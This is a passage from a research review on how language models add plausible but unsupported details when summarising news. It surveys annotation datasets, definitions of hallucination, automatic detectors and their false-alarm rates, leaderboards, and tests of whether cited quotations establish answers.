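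Tai and Li rewrote the note to require evidence in the report that the victim was deliberately targeted, and to state more clearly when to use "other". On 1,045 new reports, the model's F1 for "other" rose from 0.43 to 0.54. Its F1 for assassination rose from 0.75 to 0.78, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

Some of the human labels were inconsistent in ways that no rewording could fix. Tai and Li print six similar reports of security forces attacking suspected militants' hideouts or houses, none of which mentions casualties. The human coders labelled three as attacks on civilians and three as attacks on combatants. The model consistently chose combatants, so three of its six answers were counted as errors. These examples were selected, so they don't show how common the problem is.

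Tai and Li separated such cases by reading five to ten reports for each recurring disagreement and assigning it one of four causes: the model did not follow a clear rule, the rule was flawed, the human label was doubtful, or the codebook left the question open.

### A checking procedure

These studies suggest the following procedure for checking whether a model has inferred more than an article supports. Some steps have better evidence than others.

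1. Decide how to treat implied facts before the check begins. For police presence, the rule might accept "officers arrested two marchers at the scene" and reject a blocked road, however likely it is that police came to clear it. The evidence for this step is indirect. Clearer rules improved a model's agreement with human labels in Tai and Li's test, but they did not test whether the new rules also helped human checkers.

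2. Read the article and record an answer before looking at the model's label or rationale. This step has the best support, from Schroeder and colleagues' experiment. Because people may still change their minds afterwards, as in Wang and colleagues' study, the checker should keep the first answer and record any change separately, with the reason for it.

3. Mark the sentence in the article that supports each claim. This is sensible, but none of these studies tested whether it makes checkers more accurate. Its main benefit is that it exposes a missing premise. A checker looking for police in the article about David Duke's oath would have found no sentence to mark.

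4. Have a second person repeat the check without seeing the first person's answers. There is good evidence that one checker can miss a lot, but less that a second one solves the problem, since both may accept the same plausible inference. They should discuss their disagreements only after both have finished.

5. Report the number of items checked, how they were selected, the number of errors of each kind and how often the checkers agreed before discussion. This doesn't improve the check itself, but it lets readers calculate the limits of the result. Overall agreement is not enough when errors are rare. If two checkers each find three errors in 100 rationales and have none in common, they agree on 94% of the rationales but not on a single error.

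## Annotated summaries: how often models add plausible details

Lin and Zhang checked one question about each article. Other researchers have asked trained annotators to compare whole summaries with their sources and mark every unsupported passage. These annotations show how often models add details, but the counts depend heavily on how annotators are told to treat plausible inferences.

### Circumstantial inference in summaries of conversations

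The most detailed study of plausible additions, by Ramprasad and colleagues, used dialogues from two datasets. SAMSum contains short text chats that linguists wrote about everyday topics, and DialogSum contains spoken dialogues. GPT-4 and Alpaca-13B, a smaller open model, summarised the dialogues without worked examples. The researchers compared the results with summaries by older, smaller models trained specifically for summarising, such as BART.

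Two fact-checkers marked passages that distorted the conversation or added information without evidence. Their instructions exempted common knowledge and logical inferences, but not details that depended on outside facts or further deductions. A linguist on the research team then sorted the errors by type.

| Type of error | GPT-4 and Alpaca | BART |
|---|---|---|
| Circumstantial inferences, share of all errors | 38% | 1% |
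| Logical errors, share of all errors | 17% | Over 50% |
| Statements or actions credited to the wrong person, share of reference errors | 58% | 5% |

A drop in other errors can't by itself explain why the share rose from 1% to 38%. If the number of circumstantial inferences had stayed the same, the newer models would have made fewer than three errors for every 100 by BART. But about 23% of GPT-4's summaries still contained an error, and Alpaca had a higher error rate than BART.

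In one conversation, Peyton complains about having asked for a video game, and Cameron replies, "Honey, I am not having enough time to come home." The summary describes Peyton as Cameron's daughter. Ramprasad and colleagues consider this a reasonable guess because, as the philosopher Paul Grice argued, cooperative speakers leave out what both of them already know. But "honey" fits a partner as well as a daughter. Greg also calls Betsy "honey" in the conversation about Johnny, where GPT-4 took the speakers to be the boy's parents.

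Automatic checks had trouble with the newer models' summaries. Four existing methods scored between 40% and 50% on balanced accuracy, where 50% is no better than guessing. ChatGPT scored about 60% when asked whether a summary was consistent with the dialogue. The best method used a separate prompt for each type of error, including one that defined circumstantial inference. It scored 70% but found only about 31% of the marked text. These scores cover all types of error, but the separate prompts were particularly helpful for circumstantial inferences.

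The 38% share may not hold for news. Friends chatting leave out shared knowledge, so a model that fills the gap will often be right. Reporters write for strangers and must include most of what readers need to know, so a detail missing from a news story is weaker evidence that everyone takes it for granted. Error rates differ too. Ramprasad and colleagues cite a rate below 5%, from *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization* (2023), for news summaries by GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model.

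### News summaries in RAGTruth

*RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) is a much larger set that includes news. Six models summarised 943 articles, 628 from the CNN/Daily Mail collection and 315 more recent ones. Two annotators with degrees in English, communications or a related field independently marked each summary, and a third review followed if they differed considerably.

| Model | Summaries with a marked passage | Marked passages per 100 words | Marked passages that may be true |
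|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 5.7% | 0.05 | 14 of 60 |
| GPT-4 | 7.8% | 0.08 | 10 of 80 |
| Llama 2 70B | 22.5% | 0.26 | 27 of 245 |
| Llama 2 13B | 31.3% | 0.41 | 28 of 342 |
| Llama 2 7B | 46.0% | 0.58 | 44 of 517 |
| Mistral 7B | 65.4% | 0.86 | 52 of 828 |

These models date from 2023, so the rates are mainly of historical interest. Within the Llama 2 family, larger models made fewer errors. Longer articles led to more errors, with an average of 0.29 marked passages per summary for the shortest third of articles and 0.44 for the longest third.

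The annotators sorted passages into four types: evident conflict with the source, subtle conflict, evident "baseless" information and subtle baseless information. Subtle baseless information is close to unsupported inference, since it covers inferred details and assumptions about what is normal. In one example, a recipe calls for stirring in onions and bacon, and the model writes "cooked onions". In an example of evident baseless information, a summary says a divorced couple "later reconciled", when the source reports only that the woman met her ex-husband's former bandmates at a premiere decades later. Across news and the dataset's two other tasks, baseless information was more common than conflict.

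The final column of the table covers added details that may well be true, such as the name of a local officer. RAGTruth's annotators mark these as hallucinations but give them an extra label, so users of the data can leave them out. Doing so removes 8% of the marked passages in the news summaries overall, but 23% of GPT-3.5's. The share of GPT-3.5's summaries with an error would fall from 5.7% to as little as 4.2%. The label only marks details that may be true, so it doesn't separate inferences from facts learned in training.

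### What newer sets show

*The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2025) presents annotations of 2,044 sentences from 412 summaries by GPT-5 and other models. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, is the newest model in these annotated sets. The summarised passages came from collections built to test inference, fact-checking and summarising, so they aren't an ordinary sample of news.

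Their main addition is a category called "Out-Dependent", for sentences that the document entails only in combination with outside knowledge. With D for the document, E for outside knowledge and s for the sentence, this means D ⊭ s but D ∪ E ⊨ s. For example, an article reports that the golfer Jack Nicklaus collected his sixth green jacket in 1986, and the summary credits him with six Masters Tournament wins. To infer this from the article, a reader has to know that the winner of the Masters receives a green jacket.

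Overall, the document supported 74% of the sentences. Another 15% were unfaithful, 9% were Out-Dependent, and fewer than 1% were ambiguous. The unfaithful share was 3% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 6% for GPT-5 and 32% for Qwen3-8B, a small open model. Another 16% of GPT-5's sentences were Out-Dependent or ambiguous, so its error rate per sentence is 6% if only clear errors count and about 22% if uncertain cases are included.

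The new Out-Dependent category doesn't isolate unsupported inference either, because it combines stable background knowledge, such as the meaning of a green jacket, with guesses that turn out to be right. Annotators could use web searches to establish outside knowledge. If a model guessed that police attended the Eastbrook march, the guess would be Out-Dependent if a local newspaper confirmed it and Fabricated if there were no such report.

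A dataset based entirely on news suggests that added details may not be the main problem. For *Constructing a Dataset for Hallucination Detection in Japanese Summarization* (Tanaka, Keyaki and Komachi, 2026), six annotators labeled 390 summaries of BBC News articles in Japanese by GPT-4o and two open models. The most common error was combining words from the article incorrectly, such as writing that a woman questioned a man when the police had questioned him. The final labels include 151 of these errors, 63 cases of added information and 44 paraphrases that changed the meaning.

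These figures show the mix of errors, not how often they occur, because the researchers first used GPT-4o to select articles with at least one summary that looked faulty. If GPT-4o tends to miss plausible inferences, this selection also makes added information look rarer than it is.

### How far annotators agree

Annotators agree more on whether a text contains an error than on where it is. Across all three RAGTruth tasks, the two annotators agreed on 91.8% of whole responses but only 78.8% of marked passages. In Ramprasad and colleagues' study, the fact-checkers' marked passages matched with an F1 of 67%.

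Agreement was lower among Tanaka and colleagues' annotators, who had to judge each sentence. Working independently, they reached a kappa of 0.39, which is on the same scale as Krippendorff's alpha. Kappa was 0.51 on a different group of summaries, where they could review their labels after seeing everyone else's. For 149 of the 1,938 sentences, only one of the six annotators marked an error. Some of these are probably real errors that the other five missed, and others are cases where one annotator was unusually strict.

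Annotators' background knowledge also affects their labels. When a summary replaced Weibo, a Chinese social network, with WeChat, a different service, two annotators labelled the change as added information, two as a bad paraphrase and two as faithful. In *Factored Verification* (George and Stuhlmüller, 2023), contractors without specialist knowledge reached only 38% agreement on unsupported claims in summaries of academic abstracts.

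In FaithBench, Bao and colleagues' dataset of summaries, graduate students marked passages using three labels. A passage is "questionable" if people would disagree about whether it is a hallucination. It is "benign" if it is clearly a hallucination but common sense, reasoning or world knowledge supports it, so that a reader would accept or welcome it. All other hallucinations are "unwanted".

Ding and colleagues argue that these labels are too subjective to apply consistently. In one FaithBench summary, a golfer ties a record by scoring two holes-in-one, but the record in the article is five holes-in-one by all players in one day. One of the four annotators labelled the sentence benign and two labelled it questionable. Ding and colleagues consider it a plain fabrication.

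The rule for combining annotators' labels can matter as much as the labels. In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) re-examined two older sets of news summaries, each labelled by three experts. SummEval counts a summary as faulty if any expert gives it less than full marks for consistency, while QAGS-C counts a sentence as faulty only if at least two experts reject it. Suppose each expert independently has a one-in-three chance of rejecting a borderline inference. The first rule would count it as an error 70% of the time (1 − (2/3)³), and the second only 26%.

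Atasoy and colleagues asked two people to review summaries on which the original label, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash did not all agree. After the review, the share of summaries labelled as having a hallucination rose from 51.9% to 56.2% in QAGS-C and from 18.4% to 20.5% in SummEval, where the reviewers checked only 100 of the 242 disputed summaries. The original experts may have missed errors. However, the reviewers could see the models' reasons, and Schroeder and colleagues found that this can pull people towards a model's answer. The reviewers also used their own definitions of hallucination, which may have been stricter.

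Annotators might find more hallucinations and agree more often if they correct the text instead of marking passages. They did in Liu, Chen and colleagues' *Annotating Hallucinations in Question-Answering using Rewriting* (2025), but the texts were answers to questions in Chinese, not news summaries.

### Strict and lenient definitions

Much of the disagreement comes from conflicting rules. George and Stuhlmüller use a strict one. If a summary infers that the aim of a transport policy was sustainability, they count the aim as a hallucination unless the source states it. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) uses a similarly strict error list, which GPT-4.1 applies to summaries of financial texts. The list includes "Unsupported Inference", defined as drawing conclusions beyond the text.

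RAGTruth has two different rules for inferred details. Its annotation scheme counts them as subtle baseless information. But the prompt given to other models to detect hallucinations in the same summaries describes baseless information as anything "not substantiated by or inferred from the original news", which allows inferences. A model that follows this prompt correctly can therefore disagree with the human labels.

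In a three-sentence summary of the Eastbrook item, the second sentence might be "The protesters blocked the main road to put pressure on the council." The item reports the blockade and its location outside the town hall, but not its purpose. The other two sentences are accurate.

| Rule | Treatment of an inferred purpose | Verdict on the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| George and Stuhlmüller | An error unless the source states it | Error |
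| *From Tokens to Semantics* | An error if it goes beyond the text | Error |
| Niu and colleagues, annotation scheme | Subtle baseless information | Error |
| Niu and colleagues, detection prompt | Acceptable if inferred from the article | No error |
| FaithBench | Benign if common sense supports it and readers accept it | Probably a benign hallucination |
| Ding and colleagues | Fabricated unless outside knowledge establishes it | Error, unless another source confirms it |

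Under a strict rule, the hallucination rate is 33% per sentence and 100% per summary. Under the lenient rule it is zero for both.

The case for strict marking is that claims about motives normally need a source. If Dahl had said that the blockade was meant to put pressure on the council, readers could weigh that as the organiser's account. When the model supplies the motive, the claim has no such source, and readers can't tell that it is a guess. Niu and colleagues add that models often get detailed facts wrong when they go beyond the source text, partly because their knowledge is out of date.

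Lenient marking can be defended because people ordinarily read this way. A colleague summarising the item might well write the same sentence, and few readers would object. A strict count also treats "cooked onions" the same as an invented reconciliation, so a high rate may consist mostly of harmless additions.

For news, strict marking with a separate label for plausible inferences is better, because anyone who prefers the lenient rule can subtract the labelled cases. If annotators use the lenient rule from the start, the inferences they leave unmarked can't be recovered. Strict rules about inference can still let a summary drop attribution. Ding and colleagues, for example, allow a summary to state the content of a clearly sourced quotation as fact, so "The council ignored a petition with 9,000 signatures" would count as supported even though only Dahl said so.

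### Do people add details too?

Human-written summaries also contain unsupported details, sometimes more than those written by models. *Summarization is (Almost) Dead* (Pu, Gao and Wan, 2023) compared GPT-4's summaries with human-written ones for 50 items in each of several tasks. For single news articles, annotators found 13 hallucinations in the human summaries and 8 in GPT-4's. For groups of articles on the same event, they found 62 in the human summaries and 5 in GPT-4's. About 73% of the 62, or roughly 45, added information that was not in the source, compared with two of GPT-4's 5.

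This doesn't show that careful writers are less faithful than GPT-4. The human summaries followed the pattern of existing collections, which take summaries from news sites, so their writers may have known things that the supplied articles left out. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization*, summaries that freelance writers produced for the test received much higher ratings than those from two widely used news collections. A "human-written" summary can therefore be anything from a careful summary to a few lines published for another purpose.

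Whether a headline counts as supported depends on how much of the article is treated as the source. For *Improving Truthfulness of Headline Generation*, Matsumaru, Takase and Okazaki (2020) asked three people to judge whether news texts entailed their published headlines, using 1,000 pairs in English and 1,000 in Japanese. The full article entailed the headline in 92.8% of the English pairs and 94.2% of the Japanese ones. When the judges had only the first sentence in English, or the first three in Japanese, the figures dropped to 70.3% and 61.4%. Most of the headlines that these openings didn't support were supported further down the article, but about 6% to 7% of all headlines were not supported even by the full text.

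## Automatic detection and the scores it gives to different models

Checking a summary by hand takes minutes, so people who want to check thousands of summaries or compare dozens of models usually use software. An automatic detector compares a model's output with the source and estimates whether the source supports it. Editors can use these estimates to find individual errors, and researchers use them to calculate hallucination rates and rank models. The detector's own mistakes affect both uses.

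### How detectors work

The simplest detector is an entailment classifier, which developers train on pairs of texts with human labels. It estimates the probability that an article entails its summary, and flags the summary if that probability is below a cut-off, often 0.5. This is fast and takes little compute, but a single score doesn't show which part of the summary is unsupported.

Other detectors split the summary into claims and check each one separately. Suppose a model summarises the Eastbrook item as "Police looked on as about 300 people marched through the town on Saturday." The detector uses a language model to split this into three claims: about 300 people marched through the town, they marched on Saturday, and police looked on. It then compares each claim with the item, which supports the first two but not the claim about the police.

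A span detector marks the exact words that lack support, in this case "Police looked on". Developers usually train it on texts, such as those in RAGTruth, in which annotators have marked the errors.

A model judge is a general-purpose language model that receives the source, the summary and written instructions, and returns a verdict, often with reasons. The instructions can include examples. For example, *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) introduces FaithJudge, which is guided by human-annotated examples. A model judge can also check separate claims or mark spans, so these methods overlap.

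### Multiplying claim probabilities

After splitting a summary into claims, a detector has to combine the results. George and Stuhlmüller asked GPT-4 whether the source supported each claim and used the probability it gave to "Yes" as the claim's score. They then multiplied the scores:

P(summary) = P(claim 1) × P(claim 2) × … × P(claim n)

If the three Eastbrook claims score 0.98, 0.97 and 0.40, their product is 0.38, and a cut-off of 0.6 would flag the summary. If the claim about police scores 0.85 instead of 0.40, because police often attend marches, the product is 0.81 and the summary passes.

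The formula assumes that the claims are independent, and it penalises length. A summary with 20 claims that each score 0.97 has a product of 0.54. A five-claim summary with four scores of 0.97 and one of 0.65 has a product of 0.58, so it ranks slightly higher despite its doubtful claim. Using the lowest claim score instead of the product would rank them correctly.

George and Stuhlmüller tested the method on HaluEval, a benchmark that pairs each document with a faithful summary and one that contains a subtle error. With GPT-4, splitting the summary into claims and checking each separately was 76.2% accurate, barely better than judging the whole summary step by step (75.5%). The older ChatGPT improved more, from 61.2% to 71.2%. It reached only 63.3% when it listed and checked all the claims in a single prompt, so most of the gain came from checking them separately.

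They also inspected about 100 of GPT-4's verdicts on claims in summaries of academic abstracts, and agreed with every "supported" verdict but only 66% of the "unsupported" ones. They therefore estimated that the true number of hallucinations was two-thirds of the reported number, which lowered GPT-4's own count from 1.26 to 0.84 per summary. They add that they would probably have missed many of the errors without GPT-4's written critiques. Seeing those critiques may also have made them agree more often, as Schroeder and colleagues' experiment suggests.

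### Why likely but unstated details are hard to detect

Nothing in the Eastbrook item contradicts the claim that police were present, so a detector can't catch the claim by looking for a contradiction. It must establish that nothing in the item supports the claim, without treating the blocked road as sufficient evidence.

Training data can make unsupported inferences harder to detect. Annotators often accept a statement as entailed when it adds only a little to the text, and a classifier trained on their labels will tend to do the same. Under the looser definition of entailment, which only requires a statement to be most likely true, a high score for the claim that police were at a road blockade is arguably correct, even if the text doesn't mention police.

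A strict definition of unsupported inference helps automatic detection. One summary in George and Stuhlmüller's test cited a finding that immigration had reduced waiting times for outpatient referrals, then added that policies affecting population could therefore influence waiting times. GPT-4 flagged the addition, commenting that it "may be a reasonable inference" but that the abstract did not directly support it.

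A model judge may also share the assumptions of the model that wrote the summary. Yao, Sun and Xue (2025), in *Fact-checking AI-generated news reports*, provide some indirect evidence. They had GPT-4o and GLM-4, a Chinese model, write news stories that all contained false claims, then asked both models whether each story was accurate. GLM-4 misjudged 10 of its own 45 stories, while GPT-4o misjudged two of them. On GPT-4o's 47 stories, however, GPT-4o made nine errors and GLM-4 made eight. The models judged whether the stories were true, not whether a source supported them, so the result may not apply to judgments of faithfulness.

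### Detecting unsupported headlines

Shen, Liu and colleagues developed ExHalder, an early detector built for news, at Google (*Why is this misleading?*, 2023). They collected 6,270 pairs of articles and machine-written headlines. Three people with journalism degrees judged whether each article supported its headline, and by majority vote they labelled 1,934 headlines (31%) as hallucinated.

ExHalder trains a general language model first on public natural language inference datasets, including explanations written by people, and then on the news headlines. To check a new headline, one part of the system predicts a label and writes an explanation. Another part reads the article, headline and explanation and makes its own prediction. ExHalder then averages the two probabilities.

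On 731 test headlines, ExHalder's accuracy was 84.5%. It flagged 67.2% of the hallucinated headlines (recall), and 82.6% of its flags were correct (precision). Without the inference training and explanations, the same language model had a recall of 66.9% and a precision of 76.3%, so the additions mainly reduced false alarms.

ExHalder has only two labels, "Entail" and "Contradict", so a likely but unstated detail has to be labeled "Contradict" even though nothing in the article contradicts it. The published scores also don't separate unsupported inferences from other errors.

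Some of ExHalder's explanations revealed mistakes in the human labels. Raters had accepted the headline "SpaceX delays launch of Starlink satellites" for an article about a delay in selling Starlink shares to the public. ExHalder rejected the headline because it left out the share sale.

ExHalder also gave a wrong explanation when it rejected a headline about a lockdown in the Indian city of Thane. The stated reason was that the article did not support the end date "March 31", but the article gives the date as "March end". Shen and colleagues count this as an error by the detector, but the headline was arguably misleading anyway, because the article is about the city reversing the lockdown decision and imposing narrower restrictions. A detector can therefore reach a defensible verdict for a bad reason, just as GPT-4 could give an accurate rationale for a wrong label in Lin and Zhang's check.

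### Marking the exact words

Span detection is harder than detecting whether a text contains an error, because the detector must also locate the error. Researchers usually score it by the overlap between the characters marked by the detector and those marked by annotators. If annotators mark 40 characters and the detector marks 100, including all 40, its precision is 40%, its recall is 100% and its F1 is 57%.

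Dong, Bai and colleagues reported the results below for RAGTruth in *SOPO* (October 2026). Their detector has 4 billion parameters. During training, a larger model commented on the detector's faulty reasoning and asked it guiding questions without revealing the answer. RL4HS and LettuceDetect are earlier detectors built for the same purpose, and o3 and GPT-5 are general models from OpenAI.

| Detector | Precision, news summaries | Recall, news summaries | F1, news summaries | F1, all RAGTruth tasks |
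|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOPO (4B) | 70.1% | 46.2% | 55.7% | 63.3% |
| RL4HS (14B) | 64.2% | 52.3% | 57.6% | 58.3% |
| LettuceDetect-Large | 60.2% | 35.5% | 44.6% | 58.9% |
| o3 | 40.7% | 60.1% | 48.5% | 51.8% |
| GPT-5 | 24.9% | 68.4% | 36.5% | 42.9% |

SOPO had the highest overall score, but RL4HS scored slightly higher on news summaries. SOPO marked less than half of the text that annotators had marked in those summaries. It did better when it only had to identify which summaries contained an error, with a precision of 81.0% and a recall of 64.7%.

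GPT-5 found more of the text that the annotators had marked than any other detector in the table did, but about three-quarters of what it flagged was text they had not marked. The prompt may explain some of this mismatch. The one that Dong and colleagues print for summaries asks whether the summary contains hallucinations but doesn't define the term. A general model given such a prompt has to choose its own standard, whereas SOPO had learned the annotators' conventions from about 15,000 examples. GPT-5 may also have found real errors that the annotators missed, which would count as false alarms.

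The RAGTruth summaries come from models released in 2023. A detector that does well on these models' errors may do worse on errors from newer models, particularly if the newer errors are more plausible.

### Why most flags can be wrong

A detector that seems accurate on a test can produce mostly false alarms in use, because errors are often rarer in use than in the test. Suppose that 3% of 10,000 news summaries contain an unsupported statement, and that a detector flags 80% of the faulty summaries (its sensitivity) and passes 95% of the sound ones (its specificity). It would flag 240 faulty summaries and 485 sound ones.

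| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty summaries | 240 | 60 | 300 |
| Sound summaries | 485 | 9,215 | 9,700 |
| Total | 725 | 9,275 | 10,000 |

Only 240 of the 725 flags are correct, or about one in three. In general, with prevalence q, sensitivity s and specificity c, the share of correct flags is:

precision = qs / (qs + (1 − q)(1 − c))

If 30% of the summaries were faulty, the same detector's precision would be 87%. ExHalder was tested at a similar rate. Its published scores imply that about a third of the test headlines were hallucinated and that ExHalder wrongly flagged about 7% of the others. If only 3% of headlines were hallucinated, about 23% of the flags from a detector with those error rates would be correct.

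False alarms also distort hallucination rates. In the example, the detector flags 7.25% of the summaries although only 3% are faulty. A second model with faults in 6% of its summaries would have a measured rate of 9.5%, which is only about 1.3 times the first model's measured rate even though it produces faulty summaries twice as often.

### Reasoning and false alarms

Flagging only the outputs with the most suspicious scores reduces false alarms. Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning's Razor*, found that this can work less well when the detector reasons before answering. They tested Lynx-8B, an open model trained to detect hallucinations, on six sets of questions, source texts and answers. They compared its PASS or FAIL verdicts when it wrote out its reasoning first with those it gave directly.

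The researchers used the probability of FAIL as a score and adjusted the cut-off to limit how many supported answers Lynx could wrongly flag.

| Measure | With reasoning | Without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at the standard cut-off of 0.5 | 83.0% | 71.9% |
| Recall with at most 1% of supported answers flagged | 35.4% | 46.5% |
| Recall with at most 5% of supported answers flagged | 60.5% | 59.0% |

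Reasoning tends to push scores close to 0 or 1, even when the verdict is wrong. In a related test of detecting harmful messages, a model first gave a harmless message a 9% probability of being unsafe, then raised it to 99% as it reasoned. Cheng and colleagues' multiple-choice test showed a similar effect. If false alarms score as high as correct flags, no cut-off can remove them without also removing many correct flags.

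At the standard cut-off, Lynx with reasoning caught 82.9% of the hallucinated answers but also flagged 17.3% of the supported ones. If 3% of answers were hallucinated, only about 13% of its flags would be right. Limiting false alarms to 1% of supported answers would raise that share to about 52% with reasoning and 59% without it, but Lynx would miss more than half of the errors either way.

The effect of reasoning varied between datasets. On answers from RAGTruth, it reduced Lynx's recall at the 1% limit from 30.6% to 6.9%. On questions about COVID-19, it raised the recall of another model, QwQ-32B, from 26.6% to 70.6%, because that model already made few false alarms there. Averaging QwQ-32B's scores with and without reasoning gave a recall of 79.2% on the same questions, but required running the detector twice.

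### Vectara's leaderboard

The most prominent public ranking of models by hallucination rate comes from Vectara, a company that sells software to detect and correct hallucinations. Vectara gives each model the same articles to summarise and scores the summaries from 0 to 1 with its own entailment-based detector, HHEM. A summary that scores below 0.5 counts as a hallucination, and a model's hallucination rate is the share of its summaries counted this way.

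The prompt tells the model to use only the passage and includes the sentence "Do not infer," so an unsupported inference breaks an explicit instruction. The results may not apply to a newsroom that only asks for a short summary.

A model can also decline to summarise an article, and Vectara leaves these cases out of the rate. Suppose a model would make an error when summarising half of 50 difficult articles and 3% of 950 easier ones. Its rate would be about 5.4% if it summarised them all, but 3% if it declined the difficult ones. Vectara therefore also publishes an answer rate, and its late-2025 list of leading models included only those that answered at least 95% of the time.

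The older leaderboard used 1,000 articles, and its public page, Vectara's *Hallucination Leaderboard*, was still receiving updates in August 2025. By then the best models had such similar rates that the test could hardly separate them. With 1,000 articles, chance alone could explain the difference between a 3% rate and a 4% rate.

In late 2025, Vectara replaced the set with more than 7,700 articles, some as long as 32,000 tokens (the short pieces of text that models process). The articles cover subjects such as law, medicine, finance, sport and politics. About half are complex, such as an excerpt from the technical manual of an electronic device. A news article about panic attacks is an example of a simple text. Vectara also changed the prompt slightly, so the old and new rates are not directly comparable.

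| Model | Hallucination rate per summary, late 2025 |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 3.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 13.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, GPT-OSS-120B, Grok 4, DeepSeek R1 | Over 10% each |

These figures date from the launch of the new set and are not a current ranking. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite had the lowest rate, and models from Mistral, DeepSeek and IBM came close. Several of the most capable models of the time did much worse. Rates were generally higher for longer and more complex articles, so a newsroom that summarises short reports might see lower rates.

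With so many articles, the sampling error on a rate of 3.3% is only about 0.4 percentage points in either direction. HHEM's errors are a bigger concern, and adding more articles doesn't remove them. HHEM flagged only 3.3% of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's summaries, so it can't have wrongly flagged much more than 3.3% of the sound ones. But the rate doesn't show how many faulty summaries HHEM missed.

Vectara keeps the articles private, which makes it harder for developers to train models on them but also prevents outsiders from checking the scores. The company benefits commercially if customers see hallucination as a serious problem. This doesn't show the ranking is wrong, but an independent check of a sample of summaries would make it more convincing.

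### DeepSeek R1 and its helpful additions

Vectara's figures for two DeepSeek models drew particular attention in early 2025. R1, which reasons before it answers, had a hallucination rate of 14.3%, compared with 3.9% for V3, which does not. Bao, Xu and Mendelevitch's *DeepSeek-R1 hallucinates more than DeepSeek-V3* compared the models using HHEM and Google's FACTS method. On the late-2025 set, R1's rate was still above 10%, while the newer DeepSeek V3.2 had one of the lowest rates.

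Semafor's *DeepSeek hallucinates alarmingly more than other AI models* (2025) reported that closed reasoning models from OpenAI and Google had the lowest hallucination rates in Vectara's test, so reasoning alone doesn't explain the early result. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro were both above 10% by late 2025, but the test articles and the models had changed.

Xu and Mendelevitch, in *Why does Deepseek-R1 hallucinate so much?*, also conclude that reasoning was probably not the main cause. They found that R1 tended to "overhelp" by adding correct information that was not in the source. They call these additions benign hallucinations. For example, a model might name the country when the article names only the city.

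This explanation is plausible, but the leaderboard can't confirm it because a summary counts as hallucinated whether it contains a correct addition or a harmful invention. The evidence also comes from one model, so it doesn't show that reasoning models in general make more helpful additions.

Summary length could also contribute. If each claim had a 1% chance of error, 3.9% of summaries with four claims would contain an error, compared with 14% of those with 15. Vectara's leaderboard reports each model's average summary length, so readers can check for such differences.

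### Does the quotation establish the answer?

Many systems ask models to quote the source so that readers can verify an answer, but a quotation can be accurate without supporting the answer. *Reading Is Not Leaking* (Al Ameen, September 2026), a study of what outsiders can infer from an organisation's public records, tested how often this happens.

Al Ameen created 16 fictional firms, each with a set of public records and private facts. Four language models received all of a firm's records and answered 128 questions about it, such as whether it was preparing to raise money. Al Ameen instructed the models to use only the records, answer "undetermined" if the evidence was insufficient, and support each answer with an exact quotation.

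A judge then read each question, the model's answer and the cited records, and decided whether the quotation established the answer. The judge did not see the correct answer. A second judge reviewed a random sample of 120 verdicts and agreed with 109. The main results cover only answers that were correct and came with word-for-word quotations.

Al Ameen ran the test on the original records and again after adding 64 columns and interviews that plainly stated 363 of the facts.

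| Model | Quotation establishes the answer, original records | Quotation establishes the answer, with added articles | Correct answers with added articles, out of 1,842 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 65% (35 of 54) | 90% (228 of 253) | 254 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 27% (42 of 156) | 74% (263 of 356) | 445 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 30% (27 of 90) | 74% (189 of 257) | 351 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3% (3 of 98) | 48% (91 of 190) | 440 |

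With the original records, the models often gave a likely answer and attached a quotation on a related subject. One cited a statement about the previous year's accounts as evidence that the firm was not preparing to raise money. The answer was probably right, since most firms aren't, but the quotation didn't establish it, so this was an unsupported inference that looked like a sourced statement. A program that only checks whether the quotation appears in the record would have accepted all 98 of Llama's answers in the table, although the quotations established only three of them.

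The figures improved a great deal once the articles stated the facts, which suggests that the problem is worst when the source doesn't contain the answer. Gemini's high score also depends on which answers are counted. Only 56% of the 406 answers it gave with the added articles were both correct and backed by a quotation that established them. That total includes wrong answers and ones that Al Ameen's scoring program couldn't resolve. For Llama, the share was 18% of 670 answers with citations.

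The records include interviews and articles, but the questions are about business secrets, not ordinary news events. Al Ameen wrote the study to present a competing tool that doesn't use a language model. The models also differ in size and age, so the results don't show why Gemini did best.

### Why rankings differ between tests

In Al Ameen's results, the ranking of models depends on whether the test counts correct answers or checks the evidence for them. Llama gave far more correct answers than Gemini, but its quotations were much less likely to establish them. Checking the evidence favours a model that declines to answer. Counting only correct answers rewards guessing, since a program that guessed the most common answer to each question got 479 right, more than any of the four models.

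The choice of detector can also change how models rank, because detectors have different strengths. Dong and colleagues compared how well several detectors identify faulty outputs in RAGTruth. The detector Grounded in Context had an F1 of 86.2% on news summaries and 72.2% on texts written from structured data, while SOPO had 71.9% on the summaries and 92.0% on the texts from data.

Models can also make different kinds of errors, and a detector may miss some kinds more often than others. Suppose that two models each write 1,000 summaries, of which 100 are faulty. The detector catches 30% of the first model's errors, which are all plausible but unsupported details, and 90% of the second model's, which are all contradictions. If it also wrongly flags 2% of the sound summaries, the measured error rates are 4.8% and 10.8%. The first model appears less than half as likely to make an error, even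 though both wrote the same number of faulty summaries.

To correct for this, researchers would need to hand-check a random sample of flagged and unflagged summaries from each model. George and Stuhlmüller instead applied the same two-thirds adjustment to all four models they tested. This may have made the average estimate more accurate, but it could not change the models' ranking.

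## Tests of newsroom tools and news assistants in use

In most of the studies so far, researchers chose the text that the model read. When a reporter uploads a folder of documents or a reader asks a chatbot about the day's news, the product searches for relevant passages or web pages, passes them to a model and often adds links to the answer. Tests of such products are closer to what people encounter, but errors can also arise in the search, before the model reads anything.

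### Three hundred documents on the TikTok ban

Hagar and colleagues imitated a reporter's research project. They collected 300 documents on attempts to ban TikTok in the United States: 150 news articles, 145 legal documents and five academic papers. They then asked three products the same five questions.

- ChatGPT, tested in August 2025 with GPT-5, searches the uploaded documents for relevant passages. It accepted at most 100 documents per project.
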